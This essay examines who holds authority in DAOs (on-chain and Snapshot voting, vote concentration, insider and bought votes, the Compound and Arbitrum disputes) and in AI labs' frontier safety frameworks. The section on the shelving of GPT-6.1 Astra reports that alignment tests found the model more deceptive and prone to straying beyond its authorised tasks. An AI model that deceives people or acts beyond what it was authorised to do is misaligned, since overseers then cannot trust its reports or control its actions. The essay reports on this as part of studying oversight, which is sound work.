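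The program also runs the instructions as written, even if voters misunderstood them, and does not check them against the description. In September 2021, an error in an upgrade that token holders had approved at Compound, a lending service, gave out tokens by mistake. Madhwal and colleagues note that emergency powers to pause a program do not necessarily allow anyone to undo what it has already done, and that Compound's correction had to go through the same slow governance process.

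### Votes that people carry out

Every on-chain vote costs a transaction fee, so many DAOs vote for free on the Snapshot service. A DAO sets up a page there called a space. According to Tally's *Snapshot polls*, the space's administrators are typically community members or the project's core team, and they control who can make proposals and which token is used for voting.

On Snapshot, a voter signs a message with the key to her address. According to Snapshot's account of its own design, a central server then checks her signature and her voting power, which the service fixes when the proposal is created, and sends back a signed receipt. The server stores the vote in a database and on IPFS, a file-sharing network that identifies each file by its contents. Anyone can download the votes and check them.

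Snapshot argues that the receipts make tampering easy to spot. That seems right for votes the server has accepted, but a voter whose message the server ignored would have no receipt to show. Snapshot acknowledges that the server is a single point of failure.

A bigger difference from on-chain voting is that a Snapshot result doesn't normally move money. Someone at the DAO has to carry it out, unless the DAO has installed an add-on that connects the vote to its account. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) list the risks that a DAO will not honour the vote or will hold parallel votes on different platforms, in *Slaying the Dragon*. The rules may also be easier to change. Harrison (2026) reports in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* that a proposal to close the Abracadabra project passed on its second attempt, after the quorum was cut from 3 billion tokens to 300 million.

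Some DAOs vote both off-chain and on-chain. Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, studied Uniswap, a token exchange, between September 2020 and April 2022. A proposal started as a forum post. It then needed 25,000 votes in favour on Snapshot, and 50,000 in a second Snapshot vote, before it could go to an on-chain vote. The proposer had to control 2.5 million votes to start one. Of the 48 proposals in the study, 27% reached this last stage. Somebody who read only the blockchain would have missed the rest, including every proposal rejected in the earlier votes.

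### Councils and administrator keys

Many DAOs give a small group emergency powers because ten days is too long to wait when someone is stealing from the treasury. The group usually acts through a multisig, a blockchain account that works only when a set number of named keys sign. Some groups can only pause the program or cancel a proposal, while others, often called security councils, can rewrite the code.

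Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, used its Security Council in October 2026 after thieves stole funds from Binance. *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) reports that nine of the council's twelve members approved a temporary change to the network's code. The change let them move about $30 million without the key to the address that held it, and the original code was then restored.

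Arbitrum's token holders voted on whether to give the money to Binance. According to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026), Binance posted its proposal on 5 November, and by 2 December the proposal had 160.6 million votes in favour, above the 150 million threshold. Voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days, so the funds could not move before 22 December, almost seven weeks after the proposal appeared.

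The token holders' decision would take effect in much the same way as the council's, through a temporary change to the code that allows a transfer. Nine people had already moved the funds once, so the DAO's written rules, rather than its code, presumably reserved the final decision for the token holders. In that respect, Arbitrum depended on its officers to obey the rules, as a company does.

Administrator keys can be even more powerful. In OpenZeppelin's timelock, a "proposer" queues actions, an "executor" carries them out, and an "admin" decides who holds those roles. Normally, the only proposer is the voting program. A founder may hold the admin role while setting up the DAO, but OpenZeppelin warns that she should give it up promptly. If she kept it, she could make herself a proposer, queue a payment to herself and collect the money after the delay, without a vote. The queued payment would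 be visible on the ledger, but people would have to notice it in time, and someone would need the power to cancel it.

Some voting programs cannot be changed. Tally's *OpenZeppelin Governor* explains that Compound's first Governor was one of them, so changing the quorum meant setting up a new program and transferring control to it. Compound can change the later version directly, after a vote and a delay. To find out who controls a DAO, a reader has to check who can change or replace its program, a power that was missing from HolacracyOne's list of roles.

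### Six layers of authority

Madhwal and colleagues divide a DAO's authority into six layers. The table applies them to the audit grant.

| Layer | What to find out | The audit grant |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda access | Who can put a proposal to a binding vote | Any address with 250,000 votes |
| Voting and delegation | Who holds the votes, and who lent them | Three delegates cast every vote, mostly with other people's tokens |
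| Decision thresholds | How many votes a proposal needs | 4 million for or abstaining, and more for than against |
| Execution constraints | What happens between approval and action | A two-day timelock |
| Emergency authority | Who can step in when voting is too slow | Nobody, unless the DAO has appointed a council or guardian |
| External dependencies | Which outside information or services the program relies on | None |

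The last row would change if the DAO had promised the team $50,000 worth of tokens. A blockchain program cannot look up a price itself, so it would need an oracle, a service that supplies outside information. Whoever chose the oracle, or could replace it in an emergency, would have some power over the size of the payment.

Power can be widely shared in one layer and concentrated in another. For example, anyone may be able to buy tokens and vote, while a few large delegates decide most votes and a council of twelve can change the code. Madhwal and colleagues developed the layers partly from nine well-documented DAOs, which they chose for their variety. They don't claim the list is complete.

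It is still a good starting point for an authority map, and more thorough than what most people would produce from memory. It covers accountability less fully. Token holders can penalize a delegate by taking their votes away, but the Governor does not require the delegate to explain anything, so the relationship only partly meets Bovens's definition of accountability. For emergency powers, Madhwal and colleagues do ask whether token holders can review what a council did and replace its members.

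### What the chain does not record

The ledger records addresses but not who controls them. Two delegate addresses could belong to the same person, or one could belong to a company with twenty staff. People can choose to attach a public name to their address. An organisation can therefore have an excellent authority map and decision records but identify some current holders of authority only by address. Bongaerts and colleagues had to combine blockchain data with information from elsewhere to find out which large Uniswap voters had ties to Andreessen Horowitz, an early venture capital investor.

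The record also omits private agreements. If the audit team had paid delegate A for a vote, the entry would look the same. Madhwal and colleagues say that showing manipulation would take specific evidence, such as a documented side payment or a temporary loan of tokens linked to the vote. Promises not to act are also hard to check. Uniswap's core team publicly committed to stay out of votes and proposals, but Bongaerts and colleagues note that outsiders may struggle to verify this case by case. An outsider would need to know which addresses belonged to the team.

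A voting entry contains only the reason the voter chose to write. Delegate C mentioned a former job with the audit team, which may be true, but C might also have been hoping for another job there. The arguments that changed people's minds may have taken place on a forum, on a group call or in private messages, and they aren't on the blockchain unless someone puts them there.

Finally, much of a DAO's work happens off the ledger. The ledger proves that the audit team received 500,000 tokens, but not that it did the audit. In the Arbitrum case, CoinLab reports that the transfer to Binance depended on legal restrictions and on agreements to protect the Arbitrum Foundation, the company Offchain Labs and the council's members from liability. A court had also issued an injunction on 18 November. Someone following only the on-chain vote could have missed that a judge might hold up the payment.

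## What have on-chain voting records revealed, and what have they missed?

Anyone can download a DAO's votes, so researchers can measure how its members divide power without relying on what its leaders say. They have found that a few addresses usually hold most of the votes. They can learn much less from the same data about who controls those addresses or what the voters agreed beforehand.

### Two measures of concentration

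The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists also use to measure competition in a market, adds up the squares of all the delegates' shares of the votes:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index is 1 if one delegate has every vote and close to 0 if many delegates have small shares. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of delegates who together hold more than half the votes.

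Suppose five delegates in one DAO each have 20% of the votes. The HHI is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 and the Nakamoto coefficient is 3. In a second DAO, one delegate has 45% and 55 others have 1% each. The HHI is almost the same, at 0.45² + 55 × 0.01² ≈ 0.21, but the Nakamoto coefficient is 7, because the largest delegate needs six allies to reach a majority. The second DAO therefore looks less concentrated by the Nakamoto coefficient, even though its largest delegate would be outvoted only if at least 46 of the other 55 voted the other way.

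### How concentrated are the votes?

Madhwal and colleagues measured DAOs as they stood on 5 October 2026. They started with all 7,864 organisations listed on Tally, a website for on-chain voting. They dropped test organisations, those that had never had a proposal, and those whose tokens they could not reliably match to market prices. This left 54 DAOs, 52 of which had data on delegates.

| Measure | DAOs | Median | Range |
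|---|---|---|---|
| Largest delegate's share of delegated votes | 52 | 42% | 5% to 100% |
| Ten largest delegates' share | 52 | 98% | 39% to 100% |
| HHI | 52 | 0.25 | 0.02 to 1 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 52 | 2 | 1 to 15 |
| Votes cast, as a share of all tokens | 50 | 4% | 0% to 100% |

In 24 DAOs, the largest delegate alone had enough votes to meet the quorum. Madhwal and colleagues describe this as about two-thirds, but they count only the 38 DAOs whose delegates could together meet the quorum. In 11 others, all the delegates together fell short, so token holders had formal authority over their organisation but could not pass any proposal until more of them delegated their tokens. Including those 11 lowers the share to 24 out of 49, or about half.

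A proposal that meets quorum can still fail if enough other delegates vote against it. Madhwal and colleagues warn that their figures do not show that anyone has captured a DAO, or that large delegates work together. A delegate with 42% of the votes may have received them from hundreds of holders who can take them back. But the figures may understate concentration, because one person can control several addresses. They also leave out DAOs that vote only on Snapshot.

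Low turnout makes large holders more powerful. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half of all tokens vote and small holders favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders can then defeat it with just over an eighth of all tokens. Out of every 100 tokens, suppose large holders cast 12.6 against the proposal, while small holders cast about 24.9 for it and 12.5 against. The proposal loses by 25.1 to 24.9.

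Some evidence suggests that concentration does harm. Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, studied 570 DAOs between July 2020 and September 2024. When a DAO's HHI was one standard deviation higher, deposits in its service grew 3.9 percentage points more slowly the following week. They argue that a large holder can push through proposals that benefit only that holder, and that other users then stay away. Growth was slowest where the largest holder had a medium-sized share, enough to swing votes easily but not enough to suffer most of the damage. Madhwal and colleagues found no reliable link between concentration and the market value of a DAO's tokens, but they compared only 28 DAOs, too few to detect anything but a strong link.

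### Insiders' votes

Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023), in *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined how often the people who build and run DAOs also decide the votes. They studied 872 DAOs that voted on Snapshot between November 2020 and December 2022. They identified insiders as voters whose addresses had also registered a project's name, administered its voting page or created its programs.

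Insiders had little weight in most DAOs, casting a median of about 4% of the votes. But in 66 DAOs (7.5%), people who had helped to build or run that DAO or another one cast more than half the votes on average. In nine DAOs, nobody else voted. In 178 DAOs (20%), the DAO's own insiders decided at least one proposal, meaning they cast most of the winning votes and had more votes by themselves than the runner-up option. These figures are probably too low, because an insider who votes from a second address not linked to them looks like any other voter.

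Kitzler and colleagues also checked who owned the tokens in the days before 8,116 of the votes. In 1,202 of them (15%), the majority shifted, and these shifts became much more frequent as the vote approached. Han, Lee and Li cite Cong and colleagues (2025), who found abnormal trading around governance proposals, often by insiders. A late purchase isn't necessarily improper, since anyone who cares about a proposal has a reason to buy tokens before the vote. Trading by insiders is more worrying, because they may know before other holders how a vote will go or how it will affect the price.

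### Voters who act together

Bongaerts and colleagues found that Uniswap delegates with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, an early investor, attracted far more votes from other token holders than unconnected delegates did. The firm took part in eleven on-chain votes between September 2020 and April 2022, and its affiliates opposed it in only one. Bongaerts and colleagues suspect "window-dressing", in which the firm appears to share power while keeping control.

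This is plausible, but the affiliates may have agreed with the firm anyway, especially if it chose them for their similar views. Reputation mattered too. Delegates who had made proposals received about 59 times as many votes from others, and the effect came mainly from those whose proposals had succeeded.

The HHI and the Nakamoto coefficient would miss an alliance like this because they count each address as a separate voter. Fábrega and colleagues propose voting-bloc entropy as a better measure. It sorts voters who want similar outcomes into blocs, then calculates how evenly the votes are divided among the blocs. One common formula for entropy is

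−(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

where each *p* is a bloc's share of the votes. Four independent addresses with a quarter of the votes each have an entropy of 2. If three of them always want the same thing, there are really two blocs, with 75% and 25%, and the entropy falls to about 0.81. Two equal blocs would score 1, so this DAO is more centralised than one with only two equal voters.

Nobody can directly observe what voters want, so a practical version of the measure groups addresses by evidence such as past votes. It cannot distinguish a secret deal from honest agreement, or one person with ten addresses from ten people who think alike. Fábrega and colleagues did not intend it to, since they regard closely aligned interests as a centralising force in either case. But the difference matters for accountability, because one person with ten addresses should answer for all ten votes.

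### Compound's Proposal 289

COMP is Compound's governance token. In May 2024, a large holder known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked the DAO to invest 92,000 COMP in goldCOMP, a product of their own. According to *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, the idea was poorly received because the group's own multisig would manage the money. The proposal failed, and the group made two more attempts. In the last, Proposal 289, they asked for 499,000 COMP, then worth about $24 million.

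Michael Lewellen, a security specialist at OpenZeppelin who advised Compound, had already warned that several accounts buying large amounts of COMP were connected to the goldCOMP proposals. When Proposal 289 appeared, he wrote that the group's persistence could count as a governance attack. Wintermute, a trading firm that takes part in Compound's governance, found that under the terms the DAO could not withdraw its money by itself, because only the Golden Boys' multisig could do so. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) quotes Humpy's reply that the arrangement did not allow anyone to steal or divert the funds.

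Despite the warnings, the proposal passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* notes that only 57 addresses voted. Another 48,556 votes against would have defeated it. At that week's price, that many tokens were worth about $2.3 million, a tenth of the sum at stake.

Delegates responded the same day with Proposal 290, which would have put a community multisig in charge of the timelock and might have let the multisig cancel contentious proposals. The two sides reached a truce within two days. CoinDesk (2024) reports that Humpy agreed to withdraw Proposal 289 in exchange for Compound creating a staking product, which pays people for locking up their tokens. The DAO would control the product, which would distribute 30% of Compound's reserves each year to COMP holders who took part.

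Lewellen's warning therefore did not change the vote, but it probably helped change the outcome because the delegates were ready to react. Much of that outcome is missing from the voting record. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) marks the proposal as "Cancelled", which does not explain why the winners gave up $24 million or what Compound had offered them.

The public could also have been wrong about who would control the money. Humpy had named four other people who held keys to the multisig. One of them, known as Ogle, said they had joined the multisig long ago, had not voted and had not known a vote was taking place.

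People still disagree about whether this was an attack. Humpy bought tokens on the open market and won under the published rules, much as an investor might buy shares to win a company vote. But company directors usually owe duties to all shareholders, and nothing in Compound's voting program required Humpy to consider the other holders. In 2022, Humpy had already used several wallets to control more than half the votes at Balancer, another financial service run by a DAO, and anyone who counted those wallets as separate voters would have missed the majority.

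### Arbitrum's first proposal

In spring 2023, holders of Arbitrum's ARB token voted on their first governance proposal, AIP-1. The package included giving the Arbitrum Foundation 750 million ARB, worth nearly $1 billion, largely to make grants. On 2 April, before the vote ended, the foundation said the vote was only a "ratification" and that it had already sold some of the tokens. By then, 77% of the votes were against the package, according to The Block's *Arbitrum sells tokens amid 77% disapproval, claims DAO governance 'working as intended'* (2023).

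CoinDesk's *Arbitrum Foundation Sold ARB Tokens Ahead of 'Ratification' Vote; ARB Falls* (2023) traces the news of the sale to a blog post by Patrick McCorry, who worked for the foundation. Token transfers are visible to everyone on a public ledger, but a transfer out of a foundation's address could be a sale, a loan or a move between its own accounts. McCorry explained in the post that the foundation was already spending from a budget that the token holders thought they were still deciding.

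The price of ARB fell, and the foundation soon backed down. Blockworks' *Arbitrum Walks Back $1B Proposal* reports that the foundation agreed to split the package and hold a separate vote on the 750 million ARB. The foundation confirmed that it had exchanged some tokens for stablecoins, which are designed to keep a steady price, and said it had sold only enough to cover its running costs.

Token holders turned out to be less hostile to the foundation than the first vote suggested. A proposal to make it return 700 million ARB failed, with 84% of the votes against (The Block, *Arbitrum proposal to return 700 million ARB fails by overwhelming majority*, 2023). They later approved a plan that locked 700 million ARB in a blockchain program and released it to the foundation over four years (The Block, *Arbitrum DAO locks up 770 million in ARB tokens into vesting contract*). The foundation therefore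 still received the money, but the protests changed when it could spend it. Outsiders can check the new limit because the program holds the tokens until they are due.

The original dispute was about whether the foundation had the authority to set up its own budget and ask for approval afterwards. The foundation believed it did, while many holders believed that nothing could happen until they had voted. The ledger could show the transfer and the votes, but not which view was right. An authority map with a row for the foundation's first budget would have exposed the disagreement before anyone sold a token.

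### Deals, pay and purchased votes

Employment and ownership can also give people power over a DAO. Uniswap's founder set up a company in early 2019, more than a year before the UNI token existed. The company raised money from investors, and members of the core team often received large amounts of UNI as pay. Someone reading the ledger might see tokens arrive at an employee's address, but not the employment contract or who could dismiss that employee.

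A company that employs a project's programmers can decide which improvements they write before anyone can vote. If it also owns the project's name and main website, it can influence what most users see, whatever the token holders prefer. Like control of LessWrong's web address, this power would not appear in even a complete list of votes.

Votes can be bought. Fábrega and colleagues report active marketplaces for bribing DAO voters. Kitzler and colleagues mention attempts at bribery on governance forums, and an incident on the blockchain platform Steem in which large exchanges reportedly colluded to vote with their customers' tokens. In a case like that, the ledger can correctly record which address voted without showing that the tokens belonged to someone else.

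Nobody knows how common vote buying is. Buying tokens leaves a public trace, and a payment made through a blockchain program may too, but a bank transfer to a delegate or the promise of a job does not. The cases researchers can count are therefore likely to be the ones buyers tried least to hide.

Some information outside the blockchain is also public. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) collected about 166,000 posts from the public forums of 14 DAOs, up to July 2025. They linked forum names to blockchain addresses where they could, and used language models to infer what token holders cared about. Holders had often delegated their votes to people whose record did not match those interests. This comparison would have been impossible with votes alone. However, forum posts may be a poor guide to what people want, and most users of these forums posted only once or twice.

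### Have DAOs failed?

By 2026, some investors who had backed DAOs had become disillusioned with them. *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) describes a public argument that June. Ali Yahya, a partner in Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, wrote that the industry had spent ten years "rediscovering the hard way that direct democracy is a bad idea". Jake Brukhman, who runs the investment firm CoinFund, replied that governance had "proved to be almost everywhere else but the [block]chain".

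Many DAOs have become inactive. Only 25 of the 54 that Madhwal and colleagues studied had completed a proposal in the previous 12 months. But "direct democracy" is an odd description of organisations in which the largest delegate typically holds 42% of the delegated votes and only about 4% of all tokens take part. It is especially odd coming from a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, given how the firm's affiliates voted at Uniswap. If these DAOs failed, they were more like failed companies with a few dominant shareholders than failed democracies.

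Brukhman's criticism is stronger. The truce at Compound and the Arbitrum Foundation's early spending were both important decisions made without an on-chain vote. But he overstates the case. Humpy could bargain with Compound only because an on-chain vote had given the Golden Boys a claim to $24 million.

Simon Hudson, a member of the DAO Botto, told Weiss that DAOs were "certainly not" dead, though he accepted that many people had bad experiences with them. Botto manages an "autonomous AI artist" and has made millions from selling its work. Yahya also thinks new founders can reinvent DAOs. Weiss remains sceptical, arguing that people are messy and technology cannot fix that.

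Low turnout, one of the most common complaints about on-chain governance, may not be a sign of failure. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, points out that small token holders have good reasons not to vote, since studying a proposal takes time and one small vote will almost never decide the result. More voters also do not always make better decisions. If three people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time, but if each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them.

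This argument works best for technical questions that have a correct answer, when all the voters want to find it. It is less useful for a vote like Compound's, where the two sides wanted different people to control the money.

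## What do AI labs publish about who can approve or stop a model?

Most of what AI labs publish about who holds authority internally is in their frontier safety frameworks, the policies they use to assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of companies promised to publish such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that twelve had kept the promise and six had not. The frameworks mainly cover tests and safeguards, but most also give some account of who decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

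The table compares six labs. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI draw on the labs' own documents. The other four draw on what Stelling and colleagues found in the 2025 versions of those labs' documents.

| Lab and version | Who decides on a release | Who can block or reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a trust must approve in one special case |
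| OpenAI, April 2025 | "OpenAI Leadership", advised by a Safety Advisory Group | The board can reverse it |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Designated senior executives | Little or nothing on the board's role |
| Meta, 2025 | A leadership team | Little or nothing on the board's role |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not identified beyond "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Little or nothing on the board's role |
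| xAI, 2025 | Not clearly stated | Little or nothing on the board's role |

### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's experts write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting release plans. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

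The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The officer's duties include approving release decisions, so presumably either of them can block a model. But the policy also does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the officer's veto may be as weak as that of the fictional lab's head of safety.

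In one situation, the chief executive and the officer cannot decide alone. Anthropic may argue that it should go ahead with a risky model because other companies' models already pose most of the danger, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If that argument "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as extra oversight for special cases. However, the officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the officer may be the one who decides whether the argument played a major role and the extra approval is needed.

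Under the May 2025 version, the trust received the decision and the safety evidence before Anthropic released a model. In the current version, Anthropic promises the trust regular briefings and prompt notice once the two executives have approved a Risk Report, but it no longer promises that the notice will come before a release. The trust gained other powers in April 2026, when a change allowed it to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

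Until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy, it committed the company to keeping its own risks at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic (2026) also said that it wanted to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable. The argument about pausing may be right, but acting on it leaves more to the judgement of the two people who decide, so it is more important for outsiders to know who can overrule them.

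Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to its rules, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions since September 2023.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still only advises and cannot block a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which was still in force in September 2026, the company's leaders "can approve or reject" the group's recommendations. OpenAI said when it introduced that version that these can range from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protections. Leaders can also decide without the group, according to a clause that Stelling and colleagues quote. The board can block a model because it "may reverse a decision" or order a different course.

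OpenAI's framework understates the board's power because the company has not updated it since restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI become a public benefit corporation under agreements that set certain conditions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, these conditions allow the Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, to require safeguards up to and including halting a release. How far this power extends is unclear even from the agreements, because OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision.

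The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". By that standard, Kolter's testimony is better evidence of the committee's authority than anything in the framework. But this information came out only because of a trial, and the public still lacks details of when and why the committee intervened.

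It can also be hard to tell who holds OpenAI's safety posts. In July 2026, the head of safety systems announced their departure. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that month, which OpenAI disputes. The heads of safety systems and preparedness are among the people who can propose changes to OpenAI's legal compliance framework. A dated list of office-holders would show whether anyone still held those posts, though not what happened to the preparedness team.

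### The scores of December 2025

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks in December 2025, mostly while working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did it for the other three groups. Two more checked the scores for consistency.

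| Lab | Overall | Governance | Board oversight | Oversight body outside the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less | 0% |

The median governance score across the twelve companies was 20%. On board oversight, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. Ten of the twelve scored zero on having an oversight body outside the board, and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk.

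Most companies did better at describing how they decide to release a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this, and Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored 75%. The labs were much less clear about how somebody could stop a release. Stelling and colleagues found that it was generally unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

A company that copied its competitors' best governance clause on each point would have scored 75% on governance, but no company came close. Doing the same for risk analysis would have earned only 39%. The low governance scores are harder to excuse, because naming a risk officer or a board committee doesn't depend on unsolved science, as predicting what a model can do may.

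The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a lab could score well while breaking detailed promises, or score badly because it was careful but published little. The marks for board oversight depend heavily on formal structure. Anthropic lost points for having no designated risk committee, although its whole board received the safety reports. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

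Some of the scores are now out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the company has since issued five newer versions. All twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but Anthropic's current policy lets external reviewers publish criticism if they protect confidential information. OpenAI added a second framework in May 2026 and said in August that it was preparing a new version of the first, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

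### What the law makes public

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Companies must describe the internal governance that puts the framework into practice, but they do not have to name the person who approves each release.

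OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this law and its European counterpart, but the section on responsibility is less than a page long. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the European Union. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides.

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new compliance framework "watered-down" and worries that the company could be penalized for breaking it but not for breaking the stronger Preparedness Framework. For instance, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the compliance framework says the company "may" seek their input. OpenAI (2026) replies in effect that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, which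 does not contradict the criticism. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. Companies have a reason to keep their more demanding commitments out of documents that they can be fined for breaking.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required each safety protocol to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, which goes further toward naming who is accountable. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Under that agreement, large developers must publish their frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

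The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on responsibility. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to defining who manages severe risks at every level of the organisation. They must assign four jobs: overseeing the company's handling of risk, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring the owners, and checking independently that the company's risk management works. A board committee might do the overseeing, and an internal auditor the independent checking. A company that did this properly would have much of the information needed for an authority map.

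But the full document goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. OpenAI's public summary says that the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees severe risks for EU purposes, but doesn't identify who owns those risks. California's law is similar. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the law exempts both from public records requests. As in British banking, regulators can see more about who is responsible than the public can.

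### What labs publish about past decisions

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest thing it promises to a record of its decisions. In them, Anthropic must explain why it believes a model's benefits justify its risks, and review its decisions since the last report to use certain models internally. It must disclose each redaction and try to give a reason for it. At least 200 employees see the full text and could object if the public version misled readers. Under the policy, Anthropic sends internal criticism of the report to the board and the trust but does not promise to publish it, so outsiders may learn what was decided but not who argued against it.

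OpenAI publishes some decisions separately. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this threshold can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The announcement gives outsiders a dated finding and a definition to compare it with. But the Preparedness Framework left the safeguards for such a model to a future update, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not made the update when it announced the finding. Readers therefore could not check OpenAI's response against rules written beforehand.

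Other labs have published late or not at all. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report that normally describes a model's tests. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card, despite a commitment to share its results. These omissions were easy to notice because the models were public, but a missing record of a decision is much harder to notice if the public never knew about the decision.

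### The GPT-4 approvals

A decision record can help directors check what an executive tells them, even if the record is private. In late 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed releases. According to *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Altman told the company's directors that this safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

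Toner could check Altman's statement because she was a director and there were records of the approvals. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked it, and Hagey's book appeared more than two years later. If OpenAI had published just a list of approvals with dates, anyone could have checked the statement, and Altman would have had a reason to look at the list before making it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

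In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

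This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a commercial product at OpenAI, but weaker evidence about who can stop one. Jain's explanation would fit if the Safety Advisory Group objected and the leaders agreed, if the leaders acted on their own, or if the board's committee insisted. Which of these happened matters for the next model, because leaders who chose to hold this one back could choose differently under more commercial pressure, whereas a committee that overruled them could do so again.

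### Who received Mythos

A lab can also release a model to some people and not others. In 2026, through a programme called Glasswing, Anthropic chose which organisations got early access to Mythos, a model with powerful offensive cyber capabilities. The aim was to let defenders strengthen their systems before attackers had similar tools.

Critics objected that a private company was making decisions of geopolitical importance with no agreed criteria and no outside body to answer to. A rule such as "defenders first" does not solve this, because an American company may prioritize the firms that run American infrastructure, while a smaller country may think its own cybersecurity agency has a better claim. But a lab that has just discovered a dangerous capability cannot wait for governments to design a new institution, and releasing the model to everybody would also be a choice.

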